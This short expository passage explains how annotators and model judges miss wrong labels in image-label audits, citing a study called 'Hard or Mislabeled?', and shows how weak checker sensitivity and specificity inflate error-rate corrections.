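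Checkers also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, an annotator missed 29% of the wrong labels on a set of images whose correct labels the researchers already knew. If that annotator finds that 10% of the labels in a random sample are wrong, the real share is probably closer to 14%. Model judges did much worse in one part of the audit, catching only 1 of the 14 labels that the annotator considered wrong. Their sensitivity and specificity for wrong labels added up to just 1.06, so an error of one percentage point in the share of labels they flag would change the corrected estimate by about 17 points.
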